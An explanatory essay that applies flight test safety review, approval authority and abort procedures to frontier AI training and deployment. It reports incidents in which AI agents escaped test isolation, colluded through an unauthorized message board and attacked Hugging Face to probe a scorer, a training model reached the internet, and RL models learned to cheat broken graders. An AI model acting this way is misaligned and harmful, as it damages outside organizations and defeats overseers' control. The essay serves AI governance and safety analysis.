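# Applying flight test safety review and abort authority to frontier AI development

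## How flight test boards approve tests and how tests are stopped

Organizations that fly new or modified aircraft use flight test safety review to decide whether a hazardous test should go ahead, and on what conditions. The people who want to fly the test write down what could go wrong. A group with no stake in the test checks that record and rates the danger that remains. A named official then signs to accept the risk, or declines to. The crew takes off with limits already agreed, and the test stops if the aircraft reaches one.

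Frontier AI development means building and releasing frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached. As in flight testing, some steps could do harm, and developers cannot fully predict the results. Applying the flight test procedure to each such step requires someone to write the hazard analysis, someone who can refuse the step, and a way to stop it once it is running. The outline above omits details that matter for the comparison, above all who holds which power.

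### Writing down what could go wrong

A twin-engined aircraft's minimum control speed in the air is the lowest speed at which the pilot can hold the heading when one engine fails and the other is at high power. The aircraft swings toward the failed engine, and the pilot corrects with the rudder, which loses force as the air over it slows. To find the minimum speed, the test crew throttles back one engine, leaves the other at high power and slows down gradually until the pilot can barely hold the heading.

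This test is the worked example in *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. The hazard is loss of control. One cause is slowing below the stall speed, below which the wing no longer produces enough lift. The effect is impact with the ground and the loss of crew and aircraft. The same test carries other hazards, such as an engine failing because disturbed air enters its inlet, and the team should work through each separately.

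Edwards Air Force Base in California is a main site of US military flight testing. For each hazard, the test team there (the pilots and engineers who will run the test) normally writes a separate form called a test hazard analysis, under instruction AFTCI 91-202 (Air Force Test Center, 2022). The form lists the hazard, its causes and effect, the precautions, the emergency actions if the hazard occurs anyway, and an estimate of severity and probability. It is based on a simple model of an accident, in which a cause leads to a hazard and the hazard leads to a mishap. Precautions stop the cause from producing the hazard, as a minimum airspeed would in the control speed test. Emergency actions stop the hazard from becoming a mishap. In that test, the crew would want enough altitude to recover and perhaps a tail parachute to pull the aircraft out of a spin. A test hazard analysis is narrower than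 a safety case, which is a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use.

The team leaves the ordinary dangers of flying out of its hazard analysis. For example, it does not fill out a form for a bird strike unless the test makes one more likely. But for a new system, the analysis should cover all the hazards of initial testing, because nobody has yet established what normal operation looks like.

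Precautions also have an order of preference. The team first tries to design the hazard out, which can mean not flying the test. Next it tries changing the test method, then adding safety devices, then adding warnings and live monitoring. It uses procedures and training only where the earlier options are impractical. In the *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook*, the guide for the wing that tests at Edwards, Demsher (2025) asks for precautions to be written as "shall" statements that name who acts, when and how often. He rules out phrases such as "if able" because a crew cannot rely on them.

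### Two reviews and a risk level

Technical reviewers first check whether the test method will produce the data the team wants and whether it carries significant technical risks. At Edwards, the safety review normally starts only after a technical authority has confirmed in a memorandum that the test is technically sound, although the two boards can meet together for simple or low-risk tests. The safety reviewers then assess the dangers of the test method, not its technical merit.

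The safety review board needs at least a technical reviewer, an operations reviewer with experience of that kind of test, and a chair. None of them may have a vested interest, which the Air Force Test Center defines as a stake large enough for the test to directly affect their finances, professional standing or reputation. Reviewers can come from the same unit as the test team, though the center prefers outsiders, especially for riskier tests. The chair must also be a government employee, be outside the control of the organization running the test, and have a direct line to the commander. The official who will probably sign the approval should not attend the meeting, because a commander's presence might sway the rating or undercut the chair.

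In Demsher's ideal calendar, the team requests a review 40 days before the test, the board meets 28 days before, and approval comes between 14 and 3 days before. Large plans need more time.

The board rates residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned precautions are in place. Reviewers place each hazard on a grid of severity against probability. A mishap is catastrophic if it causes a death, a permanent total disability, the loss of an aircraft or facility, or at least $2.5 million in damage. If the reviewers of the control speed test conclude that losing the crew is still the worst credible outcome, the rating depends only on the probability of that outcome. The test is high risk if the probability is above 0.1 percent, medium risk if it is between 0.1 percent and one in a million, and low risk if it is below one in a million.

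The center concedes that nobody can compute failure probabilities with much confidence for new, complex and often unproven systems, so it also describes each probability band in words. A test belongs in the top band if it exceeds design limits or if a mishap occurred during similar testing. A test that approaches design limits, and that others have flown without trouble, belongs in the fourth of five. Demsher tells reviewers to work from the descriptions first. In practice, the rating relies on experience with similar tests, which is a weakness when there are few such tests.

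The rules require reviewers to consider "unknown unknowns" and the complexity of the test. Reviewers can rate the whole test as riskier than the highest-rated hazard on the forms, but never as less risky. If there is too little information to rate the test, the test safety office works out how to resolve the gap and may call the reviewers back later.

### Who accepts the risk

The board at Edwards "only advises", according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's undated *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process*. The final decision belongs to the approval authority, the official who accepts the risk. Both the current instruction and the 2025 handbook support this account. The board can recommend against flying all or part of a test, but it cannot give a rating of "unacceptable". The approval authority determines whether a risk is intolerable. Board members also cannot require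 particular content in the safety plan, which belongs to the test team.

The board does more than advise. Its rating determines who must sign, and the approval authority cannot change that rating. A commander may pass a decision upward, but the rating stays the same. The chair also decides when the team has properly answered the board's action items, and the board must sign the package before it goes up for approval (the chair may sign for everyone). The board can therefore delay a test, though it cannot forbid one. If the chair cannot get reviewers to agree, the chair decides the rating and records the disagreement, and dissenters should put their objections in writing for the approval authority.

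The riskier the test, the more senior the person who signs the approval. In the Air Force, squadrons belong to groups, groups to wings, and wings to the test center.

| Risk level | Flight Test Safety Committee: older Edwards ranks | Air Force Test Center: ranks in the 2022 instruction | FAA: risk rated before precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Operations group commander | Squadron commander | Project pilot or project flight test engineer |
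| Medium | Wing commander | Group commander | Flight safety officer, or a test pilot or engineer who did not help develop the plan |
| High | Flight Test Center commander | Test Center commander, who may delegate to a wing commander | Flight test section manager |

Low-risk and medium-risk tests at Edwards now each need approval from an officer one level lower than in the older account. The center commander still formally holds approval authority for high-risk tests, but a memorandum of August 2024 delegated it one level down to the wing commander, who may not pass it on to a deputy.

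Whatever the level, the approval authority must sign, and silence does not count as approval. The signature may carry conditions, and the resulting package amounts to a contract between the team and the official. The rules place the approval authority in the chain of command of the organization that will fly the test, so that official is not independent of it. At Edwards, the board provides independent review, and the chain of command decides whether to approve the test.

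The FAA decides who must sign the risk plan by rating the danger before any precautions, while the Air Force rates it after them. Under the Air Force rule, a team that adds persuasive precautions can lower a test from high to medium risk, so that a more junior person can sign for it. If the precautions turn out weaker than everyone believed, someone too junior has accepted the risk. The FAA's rule prevents this, but it requires senior managers to sign for hazards that good precautions have already reduced. FAA flight test managers accept the residual risk separately, in a letter authorizing their crews to fly. The FAA also has a rating that the Air Force lacks, "avoid", which rules out a test unless the team can reduce the probability or the consequence of the hazard.

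NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, also at Edwards, has a board that works differently again. Its guide *Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review, Independent Review, Technical Brief, and Mini-Tech Brief*, valid until September 2023, sets out four increasingly thorough levels of review. At the first level, the board's chair (the center's chief engineer) reviews the project alone and can end the review there. At the second, the chair calls in a few independent experts. The full board makes a recommendation to the center director only at the third and fourth levels, and it must then resolve each major objection or attach a minority report. At the fourth level, an ad hoc team from outside the project investigates and reports to the board.

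Most of Armstrong's standing board members are the center's own directors, including the director of programs and projects. The board is therefore closer to management than the Edwards board is, and much of the review's independence from management comes from the ad hoc team. To allow time for thought, the guide requires at least three working days between that team's final briefing to the board and the project's technical briefing, and at least two more before the first flight, although smaller projects can shorten this schedule. Technical briefings continue throughout the flight program. Research aircraft have one before each flight, which gives engineers time to review the data from the last flight and managers a chance to reconsider the risk.

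### From takeoff to landing

The board approves a test on certain conditions, and somebody must check them on the day. Before the flight, the team briefs the hazards, the precautions and the go/no-go criteria, which can cover weather and the state of equipment. The go/no-go decision is the last chance to call off the test before it begins. The crew then works from approved test cards, which set out each step.

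Tests at Edwards use a build-up, in which the crew starts in conditions it understands well and moves toward riskier ones in small steps, comparing the results with predictions each time. In the control speed test, the crew might begin well above the expected speed, with a modest difference in power between the engines, before slowing down and adding power. The FAA wants technically qualified people to evaluate each set of results and to have adequate time to do so before the next step. The Air Force Test Center advises that the team may need smaller steps where a prediction is missing or doubtful. Teams can reorder test cards, but a change that breaks the safety build-up has to go back through safety review.

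An abort criterion is a condition, set in advance, that requires the test to stop when it is met. At Edwards the team lists "safety-of-test" parameters, which are measurements that someone must watch live against set limits while the crew flies each test point. For the control speed test, these might include airspeed, altitude and how far the nose has swung off heading. If one of these measurements is lost, the test generally does not proceed, because the crew could no longer tell whether anything was wrong with the aircraft.

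The usual call to stop a flight test is "knock it off". The FAA tells crews to define the criteria for this call beforehand and to brief who will make it. Its checklist also covers who is watching what, and it extends the stopping procedures to people on the ground. A test can be stopped without waiting for the official who signed the approval. When the FAA takes part in a manufacturer's test, it also keeps the option to halt the work itself if it thinks the testing is unsafe.

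When a test is stopped, the aircraft may be flying very slowly with one engine throttled back, and the crew still has to return it to a condition known to be safe. In the control speed test, the pilot would reduce power on the good engine, lower the nose to regain speed, and return to a part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which the aircraft flies safely) that earlier tests have covered. Crews brief these recoveries before takeoff, along with the lowest altitude at which a spin parachute still helps and the lowest at which they can bail out.

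The Air Force uses the term "unexpected test event" for anything that affects whether testing can safely continue, even if no limit was exceeded. Such events include exceeding a limit, an unfavorable departure from the predictions, a precaution that failed and let a hazard occur, and a hazard whose cause nobody fully understands. The team puts the test on hold even if it only suspects such an event, and an independent safety officer confirms or dismisses it. Unrelated test points can continue if the team and that officer agree.

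The people running a test can stop it on a suspicion, but resuming it requires a new review and a commander's signature. The team writes an amendment that describes what happened, explains the cause, and sets out how to resume. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, and a hypothesis about the cause is enough to put before the reviewers. Independent reviewers examine the amendment, and only the approval authority or someone higher can lift the suspension. If the event has raised the risk level, the decision moves up to whoever signs at the new level.

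After landing, the crew discusses whether the aircraft approached or exceeded any limit, whether the build-up was adequate and whether the risk rating was right. The lessons go into an archive that anyone writing a later safety plan must consult. The Air Force Test Center warns its staff that this process does not make an approved test safe, and crews have crashed on tests that had passed review.

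### The stages of frontier AI development

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces for a given input. The first and usually longest stage of building one is pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. This can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. During pretraining, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can go back to one if something breaks.

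Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. In an RL run, the model attempts tasks such as fixing software or solving a math problem, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model may write and run code or use other tools during these attempts, so an RL run can have effects outside the model during training.

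Evaluation means measuring what the model can do, including dangerous things, and how it behaves. The developer's staff do most of this, sometimes with outside testers. Internal deployment means the developer's employees use the model, often before the public sees it. Release means giving outsiders access through an app, a programming interface, or published weights. The developer can switch off an app, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

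These stages overlap, unlike the phases of a flight test. Developers evaluate checkpoints while training continues, employees may use a model that is still in training, and a released model may be trained further. A flight test has a clear point of commitment at takeoff, but training has no single equivalent. The model also changes with every adjustment to its weights, while an aircraft is more or less the same machine when it lands.

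### O'Connor's proposal

In December 2023 Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force major and former flight test engineer at Edwards, proposed in *The Right Stuff for AI* that AI developers and regulators learn from flight testing. He first borrowed the idea of design standards. Military aviation has a published standard for how an aircraft should handle, which covers both the aircraft alone and the aircraft with a pilot at the controls. O'Connor wanted AI developers to share what they learn about failures until those lessons become measurable standards, stricter for a medical or military system than for one that picks recipes. He also wanted systems tested on realistic tasks, in the messy conditions where people will use them.

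The third idea O'Connor borrowed from flight testing was envelope expansion, which applies the build-up approach to an aircraft's whole performance range. Testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design and modeling most, and work outward until they have shown safe performance at the design limits. For AI, he suggested an envelope that limits where people use a system and what behavior is acceptable.

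He acknowledged that this is difficult for AI systems, whose envelopes may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's and may shift as the systems learn. The same input can also produce different outputs for reasons nobody can see. He left open whether the difficulty is inherent in AI, comes from poor measuring instruments, or exists because the field lacks aviation's decades of experience. He took some hope from medicine, where researchers have made progress with a system as complex as the human body.

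O'Connor adopted the engineering of flight test but left out most of the authority to approve and stop tests. His article does not settle who would write a hazard analysis for an AI system, or who would read it and decide whether the work goes ahead. He came closest to addressing authority when he discussed stopping, where he described limiters built into the software, alerts to operators when a system leaves its envelope, and human procedures to contain bad behavior. But he did not say who could halt a test after an alert or who would have to approve restarting it.

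## Which steps in AI training and deployment need approval

A flight test board approves test points. A test point is one specified condition at which the crew collects data, such as a particular altitude, weight and power setting. The board can read in advance what the crew intends to do at each point, and anyone can check afterward whether the crew did it.

Unlike flight testing, AI development has no obvious points at which to require approval. A training run makes an enormous number of adjustments to the model's weights with no natural break between them, and nothing marks when the model becomes able to break into a computer. The danger depends as much on the setting as on the model. The same weights can answer questions in a chat window, attack practice targets in a sealed test, or edit a company's software with an employee's permissions.

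A board's approval therefore has to apply to a person's decision to run a particular model for a particular purpose, with particular tools, permissions and safeguards. Six such decisions recur in the development of a frontier model, and each could serve as a gate, a point that work cannot pass without approval.

### From pretraining to release

During pretraining the model uses no tools, so it has few ways to affect anything outside the training system. The main new hazard is theft, because someone who copied the weights could use them without the developer's safeguards. At the start of pretraining, a reviewer has no measurements of the new model, only the planned computing power, the data, the security arrangements and the record of earlier or smaller models. But refusing approval at this point wastes the least work, because the developer has not yet spent months of computing. In late 2026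 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with the progress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The start of an RL run is more hazardous, because the model now acts, and training pushes it toward whatever the graders score well, even if nobody intended it. If a broken task scores cheating above honest work, the model learns to cheat. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that Amodei attributed some of Anthropic's own incidents partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. The model may also escape its isolated training environment. On September 20, 2026, a model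 in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Before an RL run, a reviewer can inspect the tasks, graders, tools and isolation, and can have the pretrained model tested, but nobody can yet measure what the model will have learned by the end.

A new checkpoint is harmless in storage, but a hazard arises when people treat it like the previous one, because it may be able to do more. Reviewers can compare its test results with predictions, so a checkpoint is the closest thing in AI development to a test point in a build-up. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw those abilities out. Developers may also save far more checkpoints than a board could examine, so the board could instead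 decide before the run how much training may pass between measurements, and meet only when a result departs from the prediction.

Some evaluations require the developer to reduce a model's safeguards. If a model refuses to attack a practice computer, evaluators learn little about whether it could, so they remove the refusals before setting the task. During the test, they are running a more dangerous version of the model than the public would get. Flight testing is similar in that taking the measurement is itself hazardous. A reviewer can know a lot before the safeguards are reduced, including the tasks, the permitted targets, how many copies of the model will run, what separates them from the outside world, and how earlier checkpoints behaved.

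Internal deployment gives the model real work to do and access to real systems. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A model that misbehaves there could leak data, bypass security restrictions, or damage the systems the company uses to build and monitor later models. By this stage the reviewer can have full evaluation results and a record of the model's behavior in training, but nobody has seen the model do ordinary work for long.

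Public release opens the model to strangers, some of whom want help with a crime, and to uses that nobody at the company has tried. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot undo the release. The reviewer also has the most evidence at this step, because employees have used the model and outside testers may have examined it.

The evidence improves from one gate to the next, but several hazards arise before good evidence is available. A board that insisted on good evidence would review only the release and have no say over the RL run, evaluation or internal use that came before it.

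### How review moved earlier

AI companies' early safety policies concentrated on release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a late 2025 report by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared the twelve policies that companies had published. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, while nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

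Nine of the twelve policies relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model at the "High" level generally doesn't need safeguards against severe harm until OpenAI deploys it. However, it needs security controls during development, and a model that is High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal deployment. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

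A capability threshold takes effect once someone has measured the model and found that it has reached a certain level, whereas a gate applies before a step begins, whatever the last measurement was. A policy built only on thresholds needs evaluations to trigger its protections, so the evaluations themselves can go ahead without a review.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models set to work through long tasks using tools) attacked another company during an evaluation. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, that finding alone would have brought safeguards into development. OpenAI said in an August 18 update that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging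 Face Incident*. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework and building in security and alignment safeguards earlier in development, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. (Alignment is how far a model's behavior follows what its developers intend.) OpenAI said it was not responding only to the July attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

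In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a newer monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

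In a brief independent investigation published on August 26, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack mainly aimed to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack harmed a company that nobody had given the agents as a target.

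To prevent this, reviewers would have needed to examine the evaluation itself. They could have asked why the test needed 1,200 agents at once, what would happen if the isolation failed, and who was monitoring it. A review at release could not have prevented it, because the model was unreleased. Waiting for a capability threshold would not have been enough either, since companies run cyber evaluations partly to find out whether a model has reached one.

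Reviewers might still have approved the plan. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone, and reviewers who shared its earlier confidence would have passed the same plan. But even a board that knew nothing about agents could have required the company to start with a few and check their behavior before each increase. Problems that arise only when hundreds of agents communicate might not have appeared in the first small test, but there would have been several chances to see them before the full one.

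Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

### OpenAI's three stages and Anthropic's 14 days

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment (release). In the research stage, it trains, tests and uses models in isolated environments. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and at each stage it assesses whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

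Early on, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

The scheme requires a review before internal deployment and another before release. Pretraining, RL runs, new checkpoints and evaluations with reduced safeguards all take place during the research stage, as the Hugging Face evaluation did, so a review between stages would come too late for them. A second OpenAI rule covers some of these steps. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case, which means approval applies to something close to a single test plan. How much protection this gives depends on how broad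 a safety case may be. If one document can cover every cyber evaluation for a year, a researcher could add a thousand agents without another review.

Anthropic chose to restrict a different step. In November 2026, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this an experiment. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, faster than people can follow. According to Business Standard, METR had reported that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had named AI assistance in development as one factor.

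The wait separates two kinds of internal use that OpenAI's scheme places in one stage. Using a model to summarize meetings and using it to design the next model's training are both internal deployment, but only the second can speed up the arrival of a more dangerous model. A developer could reasonably approve a model for summarizing meetings while withholding approval for training design.

Fourteen days is short even by the standard of Amodei's own essay, in which he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the offer as inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach its most dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would total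 84 days.

For a review board, the length of a wait matters less than what happens when it ends. At NASA's Armstrong center, someone has to make a decision after the minimum waits. Anthropic's wait, as announced, ends after a fixed number of days, regardless of what anyone has learned. Requiring a decision at the end would make it a gate. Reviewers would then face a harder problem because, as Business Standard noted, the field has no common method for determining whether a model can safely help train its successor.

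### When an approval should lapse

A flight test approval covers only the plan the reviewers read, so a team at Edwards needs a new review to depart from the safety build-up and an amendment to resume testing after an unexpected event.

The same principle would tie an AI approval to the facts on which the reviewers relied. Suppose a board has approved an RL run in which a model fixes software in a sealed environment. Correcting a typing error in one of the tasks does not change what could go wrong. The following changes do:

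- **More compute.** If the approved run was to use a certain amount of computing power, a run twice as long could produce a model outside the range that the reviewers considered. The approval should state a maximum, and training beyond it should need an amendment.
- **New tools.** A model that could only edit files may gain a web browser or a way to send messages. Each tool creates a new route by which a mistake can reach the outside world.
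- **New permissions.** The same tool can be more dangerous with wider access. A model that could read the company's code may receive permission to change it.

Reduced safeguards, a large increase in the number of agents and a new channel between them should also count as changes that need approval. A finding can undermine an approval even when nobody has changed the job. If a checkpoint does far better on a hacking test than anyone predicted, the earlier analysis describes a weaker model. OpenAI treated its August finding about Astra somewhat like this, extending its stricter monitoring rule beyond training and evaluation to all of the model's work with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

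OpenAI already records some of the information that such a rule would need. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that when the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework also calls for updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise its risk. These conditions resemble the limits in a flight test plan, but they protect people only if someone checks for them and work stops when one occurs.

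Changes are harder to notice in AI development than on an airfield, because a researcher can give a model a new permission by editing one line of a file, whereas fitting a new part to an aircraft leaves a visible trace. According to Raj, OpenAI described its research jobs as decentralized and frequently changing. A company could make the rule workable by requiring every job's tools, permissions, safeguards and maximum compute to be listed when it starts, and by using software to block any job that exceeds its approval. People would then need to review only the exceptions.

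### Too many gates or too few

Approval gates slow down the work they protect. OpenAI's stricter security rules in August required substantial engineering and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Gates can also delay safety research, since it uses the same models and machines. OpenAI moved that work to the secured environments first. Waiting for approval may also put a company behind competitors without such gates.

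Too many reviews can also make each one worse. A board that met for every checkpoint would soon approve them out of habit and have less time for unusual cases. Commercial pressure also weakens reviews. In 2025, reports emerged that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness at OpenAI, answered that automation had helped the company strike a good balance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated tests save time, but people still have to judge whether an unfamiliar experiment is a good idea.

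If too few steps need approval, some of the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. Amodei estimated in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the July attack, could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, Infobae reported. This is one executive's forecast, made while arguing that the industry should slow down, and nobody can check it in advance. But the July attack shows that serious harm can come from a step that a release review doesn't cover.

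Delay can also be useful because staff can spend some of the time on repairs that the next step needs. Postponing pretraining let Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. It is hard to tell from the count how serious the issues were, and the company might have found many of them anyway.

Flight test organizations vary the level of review with the risk, which limits the burden. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Glaese similarly described OpenAI's requirements for safe development as varying with the level of risk. On that principle, most checkpoints and routine evaluations could proceed under a standing approval with fixed limits on compute, tools and permissions. Pretraining would need a security review, and a fuller review if the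 run was much larger than any before it. The full board would need to approve an RL run beyond the range of earlier ones, an evaluation with reduced safeguards, the start of internal deployment, the first use of a model to improve its successors, and public release.

The large RL run is the hardest of these steps to judge in advance, because it is meant to produce abilities that no earlier model has had. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it trained and evaluated at a smaller scale, to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Flight testers call this a build-up, and it gave whoever had to approve the large run some results to compare with predictions.

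## Who writes the hazard analysis for an AI training run, and what it contains

Before anyone can approve a large RL run, somebody has to write down how it could go wrong. At Edwards, the test team does this. At an AI company, it could be the team that owns the run, a separate safety team, or an outside assessor, any of which could have help from AI models. Their analyses would differ because they know different things and have different reasons to overlook a hazard.

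### Four possible authors

The researchers who set up an RL run know it best. They chose the tasks, graders and tools, and they are the first to hear when someone changes a setting. Accidents often start in such details. Business Today reported that in OpenAI's September escape, the model reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which turns internet names into addresses. Someone reading a plan that ruled out internet access would have had little reason to ask about DNS. The engineers who maintained the network might have asked, so network engineers should help with the analysis.

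The researchers may also no longer notice the assumptions they rely on every day, and they want the run to start. Every serious hazard they write down may delay it by weeks while expensive chips stand idle. A flight test team has the same conflict of interest, but some of its members will be in the aircraft. The July attack harmed Hugging Face and put nobody at OpenAI in physical danger, so an AI team has less personal reason to look for the worst outcomes.

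Flight test practice suggests that the run team should write the first draft. The team has to carry out the precautions, and it will probably write more workable ones than an outsider would. People without a stake in the run then check the draft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division of labor, in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the decision-maker receives both the case and the review. In that paper, "developer" means the whole company, so the question of which employees should do the writing remains open.

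A separate safety team sees many runs, so it knows how earlier models cheated and what monitors (automated systems that watch a model's activity and raise alerts) tend to miss. Its members also care less about whether one run starts on time, although they work for the same executives as everyone else. But the team learns about each run secondhand, and a researcher can change the run after the team has finished writing the hazard analysis.

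Two accounts from former OpenAI staff suggest that it matters who writes the hazard analysis. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. After leaving, he wrote that the company was moving from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied any misconduct and wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives only their side and describes no dispute over a safety case. Even so, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to write down a hazard that would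 embarrass the company.

A safety team that writes the hazard analysis can't review it independently. The FAA has medium-risk test plans signed by someone who did not help develop them, and the same rule would bar the safety team from signing its own analysis. Few people understand the hazards of a training run well, so a company that has all of them write the analysis may have no competent reviewers left.

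Outside assessors are more independent but know less. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the access of an employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of that pledge. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, checkpoints and training data. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

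An assessor with selected access cannot list hazards in a system it has never seen, and one that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Four months is also a long time at the current pace of development. OpenAI was testing a candidate successor to GPT-6 Astra within a month of that model's release. Assessors would struggle to write the analysis for every run, but they can check one that the company has written, much as the ad hoc team from outside the project does at NASA's Armstrong center. OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its own safety cases. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried this kind of checking in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Its reviewer examined OpenAI's own analysis of a training mistake, the accidental grading of chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes out as it works),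 and mostly agreed with it.

AI models could help whoever writes the hazard analysis. A model can read every configuration file and log in a run, which no person has time to do. OpenAI reported in November that it already has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated research systems, and it expects models to do most security work soon, according to Help Net Security.

A model's training may have taught it to give answers that people like, even though it has no bonus at stake. A model closely related to the one in the run may share its blind spots, and a badly aligned model could leave hazards out on purpose. Flight testing offers no precedent for a system helping to write its own hazard analysis. The rule against reviewers with a vested interest suggests using models to add hazards to the list and having a person decide which ones to remove.

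### From a claim to its evidence

Whoever writes the analysis needs a method. A safety case begins with a claim that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and its author then has to support that claim. Buhl and colleagues break the work into four parts:

1. **Scope.** The author describes the system, its safeguards and the conditions under which the case holds.
2. **Objective.** The author states what "safe enough" means, if possible as a number.
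3. **Argument.** The author divides the main claim into smaller claims which, if they are all true, make the main claim true.
4. **Evidence.** The author attaches test results, expert reports or other support to each of the smallest claims.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone can use online. The objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes evaluations and attempts by outsiders to provoke dangerous behavior. The scope allows for some later improvement, such as from further training, but the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. They mean the sketch only to illustrate the form and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

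*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to do harm, that control measures would stop a capable model from doing harm, that the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability would be hard to argue for an RL run on a model with hacking abilities like Astra's, and trustworthiness is hard to argue while training is still changing the model. The case for such a run would therefore depend mostly on control measures.

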